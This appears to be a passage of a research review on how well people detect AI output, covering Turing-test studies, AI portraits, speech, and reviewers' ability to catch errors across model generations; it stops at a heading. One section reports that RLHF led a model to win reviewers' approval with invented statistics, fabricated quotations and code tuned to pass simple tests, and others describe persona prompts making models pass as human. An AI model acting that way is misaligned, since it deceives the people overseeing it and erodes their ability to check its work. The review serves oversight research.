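In a two-party game, "taken for human" is the share of reviewers who called the AI human. In a three-party game, it is the share who chose the AI over a real person, which Jones and Bergen call the win rate. The d′ values are rough conversions to the one-item scale. The conversion for two-party rounds uses the share of real people whom reviewers took for machines, which was 34% in 2023 and 33% in 2024. The conversion for three-party rounds is based on the assumption that reviewers favored neither chat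 window.

ELIZA's d′ stays between 1.0 and 1.4 across the series, so reviewers probably didn't get much better or worse at detecting AI. That makes the low d′ values for the language models more believable.

Interpreting the two-party results requires both the rate at which reviewers called GPT-4 human and the rate at which they called real people human. Jones and Bergen concluded that people were no better than chance at identifying GPT-4 because reviewers called it human 54% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%. But reviewers called real people human 67% of the time, significantly more often than GPT-4. They could therefore distinguish the two slightly, but they were also inclined to answer "human". The three-party format avoids this bias because the reviewer has to choose which of two partners is human.

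Against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, reviewers picked the wrong partner nearly three times out of four, far worse than guessing. According to Jones and Bergen, reviewers compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a model can match their idea of how people talk better than an actual person does. They suggest that human partners might have done equally well if also asked to play an introverted 19-year-old. Even some of ELIZA's wins came from reviewers' expectations of AI. One reviewer who chose it as the human said that an AI wouldn't be so rude.

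### One model, many instructions

In the 2023 round, GPT-4 passed as human in 6% to 50% of games, depending on the prompt. These extremes overstate the spread somewhat because the website's software gave more games to AI partners that were doing well, so the 6% comes from 18 games and the 50% from 855. But the second most tested GPT-4 prompt passed in only 31% of its 446 games, and chance can't explain a 19-point gap between samples of that size.

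Small changes also mattered. When Jones and Bergen asked for fewer spelling mistakes in a version of Dragon, GPT-4's rate was 35% instead of 50%. When they lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, from 1 to 0.7, the rate fell to 30%. These versions played only 57 and 80 games, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. With other prompts, lowering the temperature had little effect or the opposite effect.

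The third round has the clearest comparison, because the persona and minimal prompts were tested under the same rules with reviewers from the same pool. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% with the minimal one. For LLaMA the difference was 18 points. GPT-4o, which had only the minimal prompt, did no better than ELIZA. Testing with only minimal prompts would therefore suggest that people could detect a 2024 model about as easily as a program from the 1960s.

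Jones and Bergen argue that these models still pass even though their success depends on the prompt, because every AI system needs instructions of some kind and a developer could train the persona into the model. That seems right if the question is whether a machine can pass, or if the concern is deliberate impersonation, since an impersonator would choose the best prompt available. But measuring a trend requires choosing one kind of prompt. Scores with minimal prompts reflect how a model writes when nobody asks it to be a particular person, while scores with the best prompt reflect what a motivated user can get out of it. A series that began with the first and ended with the second would show a decline in detection even if the models were identical.

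### Longer games

Reviewers took GPT-5 for human 59% of the time, compared with 73% for the older GPT-4.5. However, no reviewer judged both models, and the games with GPT-5 were three times as long. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before the 15-minute round, so GPT-5 replaced it.

LLaMA and ELIZA appeared in both rounds, which allows a rough correction. All the reviewers in the 15-minute round came from Prolific, so a fair comparison uses only the Prolific half of the 5-minute round.

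| AI partner | 5 minutes, Prolific | 15 minutes, Prolific | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 27% | 17% | −11 points |
| LLaMA, persona | 65% | 56% | −9 points |
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, persona | 76% | 59% | −16 points |

The win rates of the two unchanged systems fell by about 10 points each. Either fall alone could be chance, but together they suggest that the later round was somewhat easier for reviewers, because of the extra time, the later date or the people who signed up. That would account for about 10 of the 16 points separating GPT-5 from GPT-4.5, and the other 6 are well within sampling error. So the data don't show whether GPT-5 is easier or harder to detect than GPT-4.5.

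According to *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million people played "Human or Not", an online game with two-minute chats, and recognised bots 60% of the time, so the bots passed in 40% of games. When Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 one of the published prompts from that game, it passed in only 21% of their five-minute games. The difference may be due to the length of the chats. It may also be because players in "Human or Not" had to judge and be judged at once, which left them less opportunity to ask questions, and because some of them pretended to be bots.

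### A test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that differs most sharply from Jones and Bergen's. The study ran three-party games with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Reviewers and human partners sat in separate rooms under supervision and practised with the chat software first. Reviewers identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games (d′ of about 2.7).

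As a benchmark, the researchers also played the game Turing used to introduce his test, in which a man pretends to be a woman and the reviewer must tell him from a real woman. Reviewers were right in 16 of 37 games, about as often as they would be by guessing, so the setting evidently didn't make every kind of imposture easy to detect.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other studies found that models pass. Their games against the computer lasted a median of 12 minutes, and duration had no significant effect on accuracy. This result is weak evidence either way, because only one verdict in those games was wrong, which left almost no variation in accuracy for duration to explain. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute round is better evidence. Two models with persona prompts still passed in that round, even though its time limit was slightly longer than the typical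 game in the New Zealand study.

The prompt is a more likely explanation for the 3% result. GPT-4-Turbo was supposed to play a chatty student, but also to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences" and make frequent grammatical errors. It was also supposed to wait before answering to simulate typing, which a language model can't do by itself. Unless the chat software delayed the messages, the answers would have arrived faster than a person could write them. Jones and Bergen had tested many prompts and kept the best one. GPT-4's results in 2023 ranged from 6% to 50% across prompts, so a 3% result for a close relative with an untuned prompt isn't very surprising.

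Other differences could have helped the reviewers, such as the practice session, the supervision and a shared campus. The shared campus probably wasn't decisive, since undergraduates in San Diego also shared one with their human partners and still chose GPT-4.5 over them 69% of the time. Running the New Zealand protocol with Jones and Bergen's persona prompt would resolve most of this uncertainty. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may generalise to other language models, but a test of one model with one prompt can't support that, and GPT-4-Turbo was well behind the newest models by 2026.

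### Reading a conversation without taking part

People often read conversations involving AI without taking part, for example on social media. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, tested how well such readers can identify AI, using 500 transcripts from the 2023 round, half of them with human partners. Each of 109 psychology undergraduates read 50 transcripts. They were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the people who had taken part in the conversations.

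Almost all of the decline was in detecting the language models. Readers still recognised ELIZA in 85% of its transcripts, but they judged GPT-4 with its best prompt to be human 78% of the time and actual people only 58% of the time. That gives a d′ of about −0.6, compared with about 0.4 for the live reviewers who faced the same prompt in the 2023 round.

Both groups saw the same text, so the content of the messages cannot explain the difference. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the difference is in readout. The live reviewers could follow up on an odd answer and see how long a reply took, while the readers could not. The two groups also came from different populations, since the live reviewers had arrived through social media, so Rathi and colleagues note that they can't attribute the whole drop to the loss of interaction.

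Surprisingly, readers did worse on longer transcripts. This is probably because live reviewers could end a game early and did so when something had revealed what their partner was, so short transcripts contained more obvious clues. Readers also improved over their 50 transcripts without any feedback. Many said they had stopped looking for formality and correct grammar and had begun to suspect slang that seemed forced.

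### Portraits: 85% correct in 2025

Around 2020, the leading method for generating faces was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Several studies found that people could not distinguish GAN faces from photographs, and some found that people judged certain AI faces to be human more often than real ones. If detection fell with each generation, people should also have been unable to detect AI faces from 2025.

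*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses data from 1,667 adults who judged portraits online between August 2025 and February 2026. The real portraits came from a public collection of Flickr photographs. Two generators available in July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, recreated the same people for the AI portraits. After four practice images with feedback, each person judged 20 portraits one at a time, half of them real, and never saw two versions of the same face.

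On average, people classified 85.2% of the portraits correctly. They recognised 84.7% of the AI images and 85.7% of the photographs, so they barely favoured either answer. Accuracy varied greatly with age.

| Age | Portraits judged correctly |
|---|---|
| 20–29 | 88.5% |
| 30–39 | 87.7% |
| 40–49 | 80.5% |
| 50–59 | 71.8% |
| 60–69 | 65.9% |

The average overstates how well people in general do, because 78% of participants were under 40 and accuracy fell with age. If the five age groups were weighted equally, it would be about 79%. Participants were also volunteers who found the test through online communities and social media, and people who enjoy such tests may be better at them than most. On the other hand, four out of five used a phone, which may have lowered the average. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, their first report on the data, Kim and Kim (2026) found that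 accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.23 on computers.

None of this brings the figure close to chance, and Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference from the GAN studies. Their task was narrow and clean, with one portrait shown at a time and a balanced mix of real and AI images. People may also have learned what synthetic images look like as these became common, but the study's data cannot test this.

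The method of making the images probably matters too. Each AI portrait recreated a particular photograph, so the two sets differed mainly in how each generator renders a face. About two thirds of participants said they had looked at skin texture or at a painting-like appearance. Of the nine visual cues on the questionnaire, only texture was associated with higher accuracy after adjusting for age, sex and device. People who said they had looked at the eyes, or for garbled text, did slightly worse. They might be another case of people still using rules that worked on older generators, although the study didn't ask where participants had learned their rules.

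The contrast with GAN faces doesn't establish that portraits have become easier to detect. Different people judged different images under different procedures, and any of these differences could produce a gap of this size. The contrast does show that human detection of faces had not reached chance and stayed there. The missing experiment would mix GAN faces into the same sessions so that the same reviewers judged both generations.

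The portrait study does contain one good comparison, between two generators that made their images in the same month from the same photographs. People recognised 88.9% of the Imagen 3 portraits as AI-generated and 80.4% of the ChatGPT-4o ones. Given the false alarm rate on real photographs, the d′ values are roughly 2.3 and 1.9. Most of the vision models that judged the same portraits also did worse on ChatGPT-4o's, which suggests that the difference lies in the images rather than in how people judge them. The choice of generator to represent 2025 could therefore shift that year's detection rate by eight or nine percentage points.

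### Speech

AI systems that speak have more to imitate than those that only type, because timing, intonation and pronunciation can all give them away. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73% of the time. They correctly classified 84% of human–machine dialogues and 70% of human–human dialogues, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. In the study's third category, "pseudo human", they were right 64% of the time.

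This is far better than people did against persona-prompted text models in the three-party rounds. The comparison is loose, since judging a spoken dialogue differs from questioning two partners by text. Still, detection evidently doesn't fall to chance at the same time for typed and spoken conversation, even though the language models behind them improve together. The AI judges did much worse here than GPT-5 did on short written answers. Nine models averaged 45% on the recordings, and several called nearly everything human. A transcript would remove the acoustic evidence for both human and AI judges, so a speech system's score may depend heavily on whether people hear it or read it.

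### What changes when only the model changes

The 2023 round gives the cleanest estimate for conversation, because four prompts were run on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With three of them, reviewers took GPT-4 for human 10 to 12 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5. With the fourth, Dragon, the difference was 36 points (50% versus 14%). The individual figures are uncertain because GPT-3.5 played only 21 to 79 games with each prompt, but GPT-4 was taken for human more often with all four.

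A year later, with the revised Dragon, the gap had shrunk to 4 points and was no longer significant. GPT-4's result had hardly changed, but GPT-3.5's had risen from 14% to 50%, a gain as large as the gap between the two models in 2023. The 14% comes from just 28 games, but even a generous margin of error only extends to about 31%. GPT-3.5 had been updated, the prompt was slightly different, and every reviewer was now playing for the first time. In the 2023 round, reviewers were more accurate the more games they had played, so losing the experienced players would have helped the AI. It is unclear how much each change contributed.

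The newer model also did better without a persona. With the minimal prompt, reviewers chose GPT-4o over a person in 21% of games and GPT-4.5 in 36%, under the same protocol and with the same pool of reviewers. That 15-point gain is roughly the same size as GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 under most prompts, and less than half of what the persona prompt added to GPT-4.5.

The questions that expose a machine have changed as well. In the 2024 round, reviewers who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time. In the three-party rounds, such questions were among the least effective, and the most effective tactics were typing nonsense or telling the partner to ignore its previous instructions. In 2023, speaking a language other than English had been one of the most successful tactics. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a preregistered test in Finnish, began from the expectation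 that language and local culture would give the model away. Final verdicts were correct in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, the true accuracy could be well above or below chance, but an advantage as large as the one in the New Zealand result would have shown up.

These comparisons support some decline in detection from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.5, but not a stable rate. A rate is hard to estimate because test conditions changed along with the models. With persona prompts, reviewers took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, GPT-4o 77% (in a two-party repeat with undergraduates), GPT-4.5 73% and GPT-5 59%. The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4o coincides with a change of reviewers, and the fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 with longer games. The portrait studies cannot isolate an effect of model generation, because the two generators in the large study come from different companies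 and the GAN faces come from other experiments.

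## Detecting errors in answers and code across model versions

Oversight depends on whether people can find errors in AI output, while Turing tests and portrait studies measure whether people can tell that AI produced it. The main studies of error detection date from 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced.

The most important figure is the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept as correct. If wrong outputs are the targets, it equals 100% minus the hit rate. Some papers call it the false positive rate because they treat "correct" as the positive verdict. Like the hit rate, it means little without the share of correct outputs that reviewers approve.

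### Fewer non-answers, more wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 language models: ten from OpenAI's GPT line, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience research collaboration. The GPT models run from the smallest GPT-3 of 2020 to a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. The questions covered five areas:

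- sums of numbers with up to 100 digits
- anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- geography, such as the largest city within a given distance of another
- science, from basic facts to graduate-level problems
- reformatting tasks, such as turning a patient's history into an alphabetical list of prescribed drugs

The researchers put each question to the models in 15 different wordings. That produced about 4.2 million answers, which a program scored.

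Most benchmarks count an answer as right or wrong, but Zhou and colleagues sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals, evasions and text that doesn't answer the question, which early models often produced. In the GPT family, avoidance fell drastically from the smallest GPT-3 to text-davinci-003 (2022), rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost vanished with GPT-4. Correct answers became more common, but so did incorrect ones, because the newer models gave plausible wrong answers to questions the older ones had avoided.

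Invented figures for 100 questions show how both can rise at once.

| | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Incorrect answers as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 50 | 30 | 38% |
| Newer model | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90% |

Part of the explanation is that developers train a raw language model only to continue text, so it may continue a question without answering it. Further training on instructions and human feedback teaches the model to reply, and has usually also penalised answers that hedge or sound uncertain. Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in both raw and further-trained versions, which let Zhou and colleagues separate the effect of this training from that of size. The further-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. Size contributed too, since larger raw models also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones. The researchers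 think the pattern may reflect developers' aims at the time, so it need not continue.

A decline in non-answers can create a false trend in error detection. Suppose reviewers notice every non-answer and accept 30% of wrong answers, whichever model they come from. With the invented figures above, they would miss 9 of the older model's 80 failures (11%) and 13 or 14 of the newer model's 50 (27%). A plot of missed failures would show the miss rate more than doubling, although reviewers' ability to recognise a wrong answer hadn't changed. A series of false approval rates therefore has to either exclude or include non-answers consistently across every generation.

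### A survey with 32 models and no slope

Zhou and colleagues also surveyed people on Prolific, most of them without expertise in the subjects. Participants saw a model's output and marked it correct, avoidant or incorrect, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake, marking an incorrect answer as correct, was rare only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can see whether a word uses the right letters. In the other areas, people's checking was too unreliable to be safe at almost every level of difficulty. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them.

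Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers* reports that volunteers typically took between 10% and 40% of wrong answers for right ones. The percentages may instead be shares of all outputs, right and wrong, because Zhou and colleagues describe their measure as the frequency of non-avoidant cases in which people believe a wrong output is correct. In that case, if half the outputs were wrong, a figure of 20% would mean that people had accepted 40% of the wrong ones.

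The bigger problem for estimating a trend is that the article plots these mistakes against question difficulty, not against the model, and doesn't name the models whose outputs people judged. Although the study covers 32 models, its published results don't compare the share of wrong answers that people accepted between any two of them. The results show that newer models gave more wrong answers and that people often accepted wrong answers, but not that people accept a growing share of wrong answers as models improve. The researchers have released the survey data, so someone could calculate this share for each model if the data identify the model behind each output and include enough verdicts on each.

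Engadget quotes José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, as concluding that "Humans are not able to supervise these models." The survey doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because many of the questions were too hard for most of the general population. Someone who can't solve a graduate chemistry problem would probably have trouble checking a solution, and the survey didn't test chemists. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain raised the same limitation and noted that the study left out GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's newer models when it appeared.

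Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded to the second point with examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". In others, the two o1 models worked for more than 100 seconds on a very hard problem and then gave a wrong answer without admitting that they couldn't solve it. The examples show that the old kinds of failure still occurred in late 2024. They don't show how common the failures were, because the researchers picked them by hand. No reviewers judged the examples either. The original study also excluded models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning techniques, both of which have since become common.

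### One model before and after human feedback

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made a more direct measurement in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect people's verdicts on a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those verdicts, and then adjust the first model so that the second scores it highly. Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's outputs before and after this training to find out whether it got better at its task or only better at looking right.

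The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and two possible answers. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model picked an answer and argued for it. The second task was programming, with problems from the APPS dataset. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote a program for each problem, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

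For the reading task, the researchers ran the training twice with different rewards. The task-specific reward came from people's verdicts on the same kind of argument. The general one came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies and choose the better one. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used a crude rule that imitated how reviewers in a pilot had checked programs, which was mainly by running two or three simple tests. The reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest tests, and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with reviewers' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

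The reviewers were 35 freelancers with experience of reading tasks and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and could run programs on their own test cases. They did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and none of them saw the same question twice. They rated, in steps of 25%, how confident they were that the output was correct, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. The table shows the results before and after RLHF.

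| Task and reward | Approval of all outputs | Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the paper's best-known result. According to the abstract, the false positive rate increased "by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS", measured in percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers approved about 60% more of the wrong outputs in both cases. The column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise.

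Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Reviewers didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on reading questions with both versions, and on programs they spent slightly longer with the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of reviewers made more mistakes with the trained model, depending on the task and reward. The programming result is the statistically weakest (p = 0.049) because it rests on ten people.

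### Sensitivity fell, not just caution

A higher false approval rate could mean that reviewers had become more willing to approve everything. They would then have approved more correct outputs too, and d′ might not have changed. The paper doesn't report d′, but the first two columns of the table are enough to test this explanation.

If correctness stays the same, every additional approval goes either to a wrong output, which adds a mistake, or to a correct one, which removes a mistake. Therefore

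change in approvals = extra wrong outputs approved + extra correct outputs approved,

change in mistakes = extra wrong outputs approved − extra correct outputs approved.

Adding the change in approvals to the change in mistakes and halving the result gives the extra wrong outputs approved. Subtracting the change in mistakes from the change in approvals and halving the result gives the extra correct ones. With the task-specific reading reward, approvals rose by 6.0 points and mistakes by 15.6, so reviewers approved about 11 more wrong outputs and 5 fewer correct ones per 100. With the general reward, they approved about 8 more wrong outputs and 1 more correct one. For programs, they approved 14 more wrong outputs and no more correct ones.

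These counts are approximate because correctness changed slightly. A two-point rise, for instance, would move one of the extra approvals from wrong outputs to correct ones. Nearly all the additional approvals would still have gone to wrong outputs, so reviewers had become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

If we also assume that the approval rates in the last column apply to all wrong outputs, we can calculate a rough d′ from these figures. For programs, it fell from about 0.9 to 0.4. For reading questions, it fell from about 0.4 to around or below zero with both rewards. A value below zero would mean that reviewers approved wrong answers more readily than correct ones, so further training on their verdicts would push the model toward wrong answers.

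### How the wrong outputs became more convincing

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often started out supporting one option and ended up supporting the other, or cited evidence unrelated to the question. After RLHF, its arguments consistently supported the chosen answer, using invented statistics, fabricated quotations or carefully selected passages. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" pointed to it, but the model had made up the statistics.

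The trained model's programs had fewer common slips, such as code that reads past the end of a list, which reviewers tended to look for first. Its wrong programs were also harder to follow, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so reviewers relied more on running tests. But the training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and these programs often passed every test the reviewers wrote. On one problem, reviewers found an error in the original model's program with their first test but approved the trained model's program, even though the original's passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%.

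Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic check for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on their models, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Capability and persuasiveness can move separately

The two versions in each comparison are training stages of one model, not generations. They have the same size and underlying knowledge and do their task about equally well. A new generation usually brings a larger or better-trained base model, different data and a different mix of rewards. An experiment on one 7-billion-parameter model can't predict the combined effect of these changes, so a 24-point drop between two training stages doesn't imply a drop of any particular size between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

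The experiment does show that error detection can change a great deal while capability barely changes. The model was nearly as capable before RLHF as after it, but the false approval rate differed by 18 to 24 points. Someone who plotted detection against capability using one model from each generation could not tell how much of a drop came from capability and how much from the reward the developer used.

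A control experiment supports this reading. On a subset of 160 questions, Wen and colleagues tested models they had trained with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more correct, and false approvals rose much less than when the reward imitated human judgment. In the reading task, training rewarded only the choice of answer, so the explanations remained unconvincing and reviewers often said they were unsure. In the programming task, reviewers became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the code was correct. A more capable model can therefore be about as easy to check as its predecessor, depending on what its training rewarded.

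It is uncertain how far this carries over to commercial models. The programming reward was unusually weak, since a developer with 34 tests for a problem would normally use more than the two simplest. That criticism doesn't apply to the general reading reward, which came from a widely used source of human preferences and raised false approvals by 23.5 points. The three-minute time limit is a more serious limitation. Nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in that time, so the reading results describe people who had to rely heavily on the model's account of the passage. They don't show what a careful reader with an hour would miss. Hurried checking is common in practice, though, and Wen and colleagues point out that people who supply feedback may spend only about a minute on it.

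### Reviewers with more time

Reviewers had much more time in a later study of scalable oversight, *Confirmation Bias*, in which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants saw a detailed answer by the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They estimated how likely each option was to be correct, researched the question online, and then estimated again. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on what to look up to check its claims.

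The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues link this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. People who know that a system is usually right start their research expecting it to be right again. So people who fail to detect errors in three minutes won't necessarily succeed with more time, at least if they don't know the subject. The researchers limit their finding that guidance didn't help overall to the simple methods they tested.

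This kind of bias could produce a downward trend in detection. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people may stop checking facts if AI is accurate often enough. The false approval rate would then rise with each generation because people trusted the models more, even if the wrong answers were no more convincing.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment that had seemed more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022), people who answered difficult questions with a chatbot's help did better than either unaided people or the chatbot alone. Only five people worked on each of the two tasks, and the analysis left out one from each group who had done far better than the others unaided. In conversation, one had seemed exceptionally good at trivia and the other at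 speed-reading.

On the factual questions in that experiment, Recchia and colleagues found that longer conversations were associated with worse results. People who ended up with the right answer sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one, and people who sent none did best. Difficult questions probably prompt longer conversations, so the messages themselves may have done no harm. But if questioning the chatbot had exposed its mistakes, one would expect people who sent more messages to do better. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's.

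That strategy raises accuracy without any real error detection. Take a reviewer who knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and a model that is right 60% of the time whether she knows the answer or not. Together they get

30% + 70% × 60% = 72%

right, which beats both of them alone. With a newer model that is right 90% of the time, they get 93%. The team's score has risen by 21 points, yet in both cases she catches only the errors on questions whose answers she already knew, and accepts every other one. If the newer model's remaining errors fall mostly outside her knowledge, as they probably would, she catches even fewer than before. The accuracy of people working with AI can therefore go up from one generation to the next while their ability to catch its errors goes down.

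In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, human involvement didn't improve on the model's accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-3.5 before answering, and half of them also saw arguments that a language model had written for each of the two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different, but those who didn't were right only 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. Without the arguments, people must have rejected more of the model's correct answers than wrong ones. The paper also cites a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It found that people and AI together usually beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone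 when the AI was better. This suggests that a human check may stop helping once a model overtakes the reviewer. However, the pattern comes from comparing different tasks and systems, and the review found no overall effect in the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments, whether on code, medical answers or mathematical proofs, used the same protocol to measure how well people judge the correctness of output from two or more model generations. Recchia and colleagues used both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they also changed the recruitment, the number of questions per person, how participants saw the model's answer and the access to online research. Any of these changes could explain a difference between the two sets of results.

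The experiment by Bowman and colleagues comes closest to a comparison across model versions, because the same team repeated it with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues obtained the data from both rounds and found the same link between longer conversations and wrong answers. Their reanalysis covers how the conversations went but doesn't compare how often people accepted each model's wrong answers. The original round had about four people per task, so even that comparison would depend heavily on who took part.

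The design by Wen and colleagues could supply the missing measurement with little change. Researchers would compare two or three successive model generations instead of two training stages. They would keep the same questions, time limits and pool of reviewers, and assign outputs without revealing which model wrote them. They would report approval rates for both correct and wrong outputs so that readers could calculate d′. Where developers still have both versions, researchers could also test each generation before and after its training on human feedback, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the base model.

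Such a study would need only about 350 judgments of wrong outputs per generation to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 30% to 40%, though it would need more if the same people or questions recur. Obtaining the wrong outputs would be harder than collecting the judgments. A model that fails half the time produces about 350 wrong outputs in 700 answers, but one that fails 5% of the time would have to generate about 7,000 answers, and few of its failures would be on questions that the older models also got wrong.

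## Errors become rarer and harder as models improve

Reviewers see fewer errors from a model that is wrong 5% of the time than from one that is wrong 30% of the time. The remaining errors are probably also harder to spot, because developers can easily find and train away mistakes that anyone would notice. Either change can lower the measured detection rate even if reviewers are as skilled as before.

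### A harder mix of errors

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, whichever model makes them. An older model's errors are 70% easy and 30% hard, so the reviewers catch

70% × 80% + 30% × 30% = 65%

of them. A newer model's errors are 20% easy and 80% hard, and the same reviewers catch

20% × 80% + 80% × 30% = 40%.

A trend line would show a 25-point drop in detection, although nobody got worse at detecting errors. The drop is a selection effect, because easy errors disappear faster than hard ones as models improve, and the remaining errors aren't a fair sample of the earlier ones. In the models Zhou and colleagues tested, for example, plausible wrong answers replaced non-answers.

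If selection is the only cause of the decline, the detection rate cannot fall below 30%, the share of errors reviewers would catch from a model that made only hard ones. Another 25-point drop would put the next generation at 15%. The rate can fall below 30% only if new models make errors harder than any in the old mix, or if the reviewers themselves get worse.

*EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge that rates teaching videos, suggests how much detection depends on the difficulty of the errors. The researchers planted wrong ratings among the judge's correct ones and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, and they objected to 10% of the correct ones. The same experts' detection rate could therefore nearly double depending on which errors the researchers planted. The study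 doesn't compare model generations, though, so it can't show that newer models make a larger share of hard errors.

### How many errors get through

The detection rate leaves out how many errors there were to detect. If the older model in the example is wrong in 30% of its outputs and the newer one in 5%, the full picture is this:

| Per 100 outputs | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 21 | 1 |
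| Hard errors | 9 | 4 |
| Errors caught | 19.5 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 10.5 | 3 |
| Detection rate | 65% | 40% |

Undetected errors fall from 10.5 to 3 per 100 outputs, even though the detection rate also falls. For someone who has to rely on the outputs, the number of undetected errors matters more than the detection rate.

The number of errors caught falls much faster, from 19.5 to 2. An organisation that judges its AI system by the errors its reviewers report would see an almost tenfold improvement, even though the errors they miss had fallen only by a factor of 3.5.

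This improvement would disappear only if the average missed error became more than 3.5 times as harmful, perhaps because people hand the newer model more consequential work. It wouldn't be enough for hard errors to do more harm than easy ones, because the newer model makes fewer of both, and missed hard errors fall from 6.3 to 2.8. Reviewers may also miss the harmful errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked the step-by-step records of AI agents missed errors that were small but had a large impact.

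More outputs can also cancel the gain. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that receive AI-written submissions, gives the number of undetected errors as

V × p × (1 − d),

where V is the number of outputs, p the share with an error and d the detection rate. Naito warns that failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. In the example they increase sooner than that. The error rate falls sixfold, but the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 35% to 60%, so 3.5 times as many outputs would bring undetected errors back to the old level.

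Higher volume can also lower the detection rate, d, because reviewers have less time for each item. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. With 2.7 times the outputs, the newer model's 3 missed errors become about 8, still fewer than the older model's 10.5. But if the extra volume lowers the detection rate from 40% to 22%, that gain disappears. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity. His own model describes how review could fail, but it is uncalibrated and so can't predict when.

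### People miss rare targets

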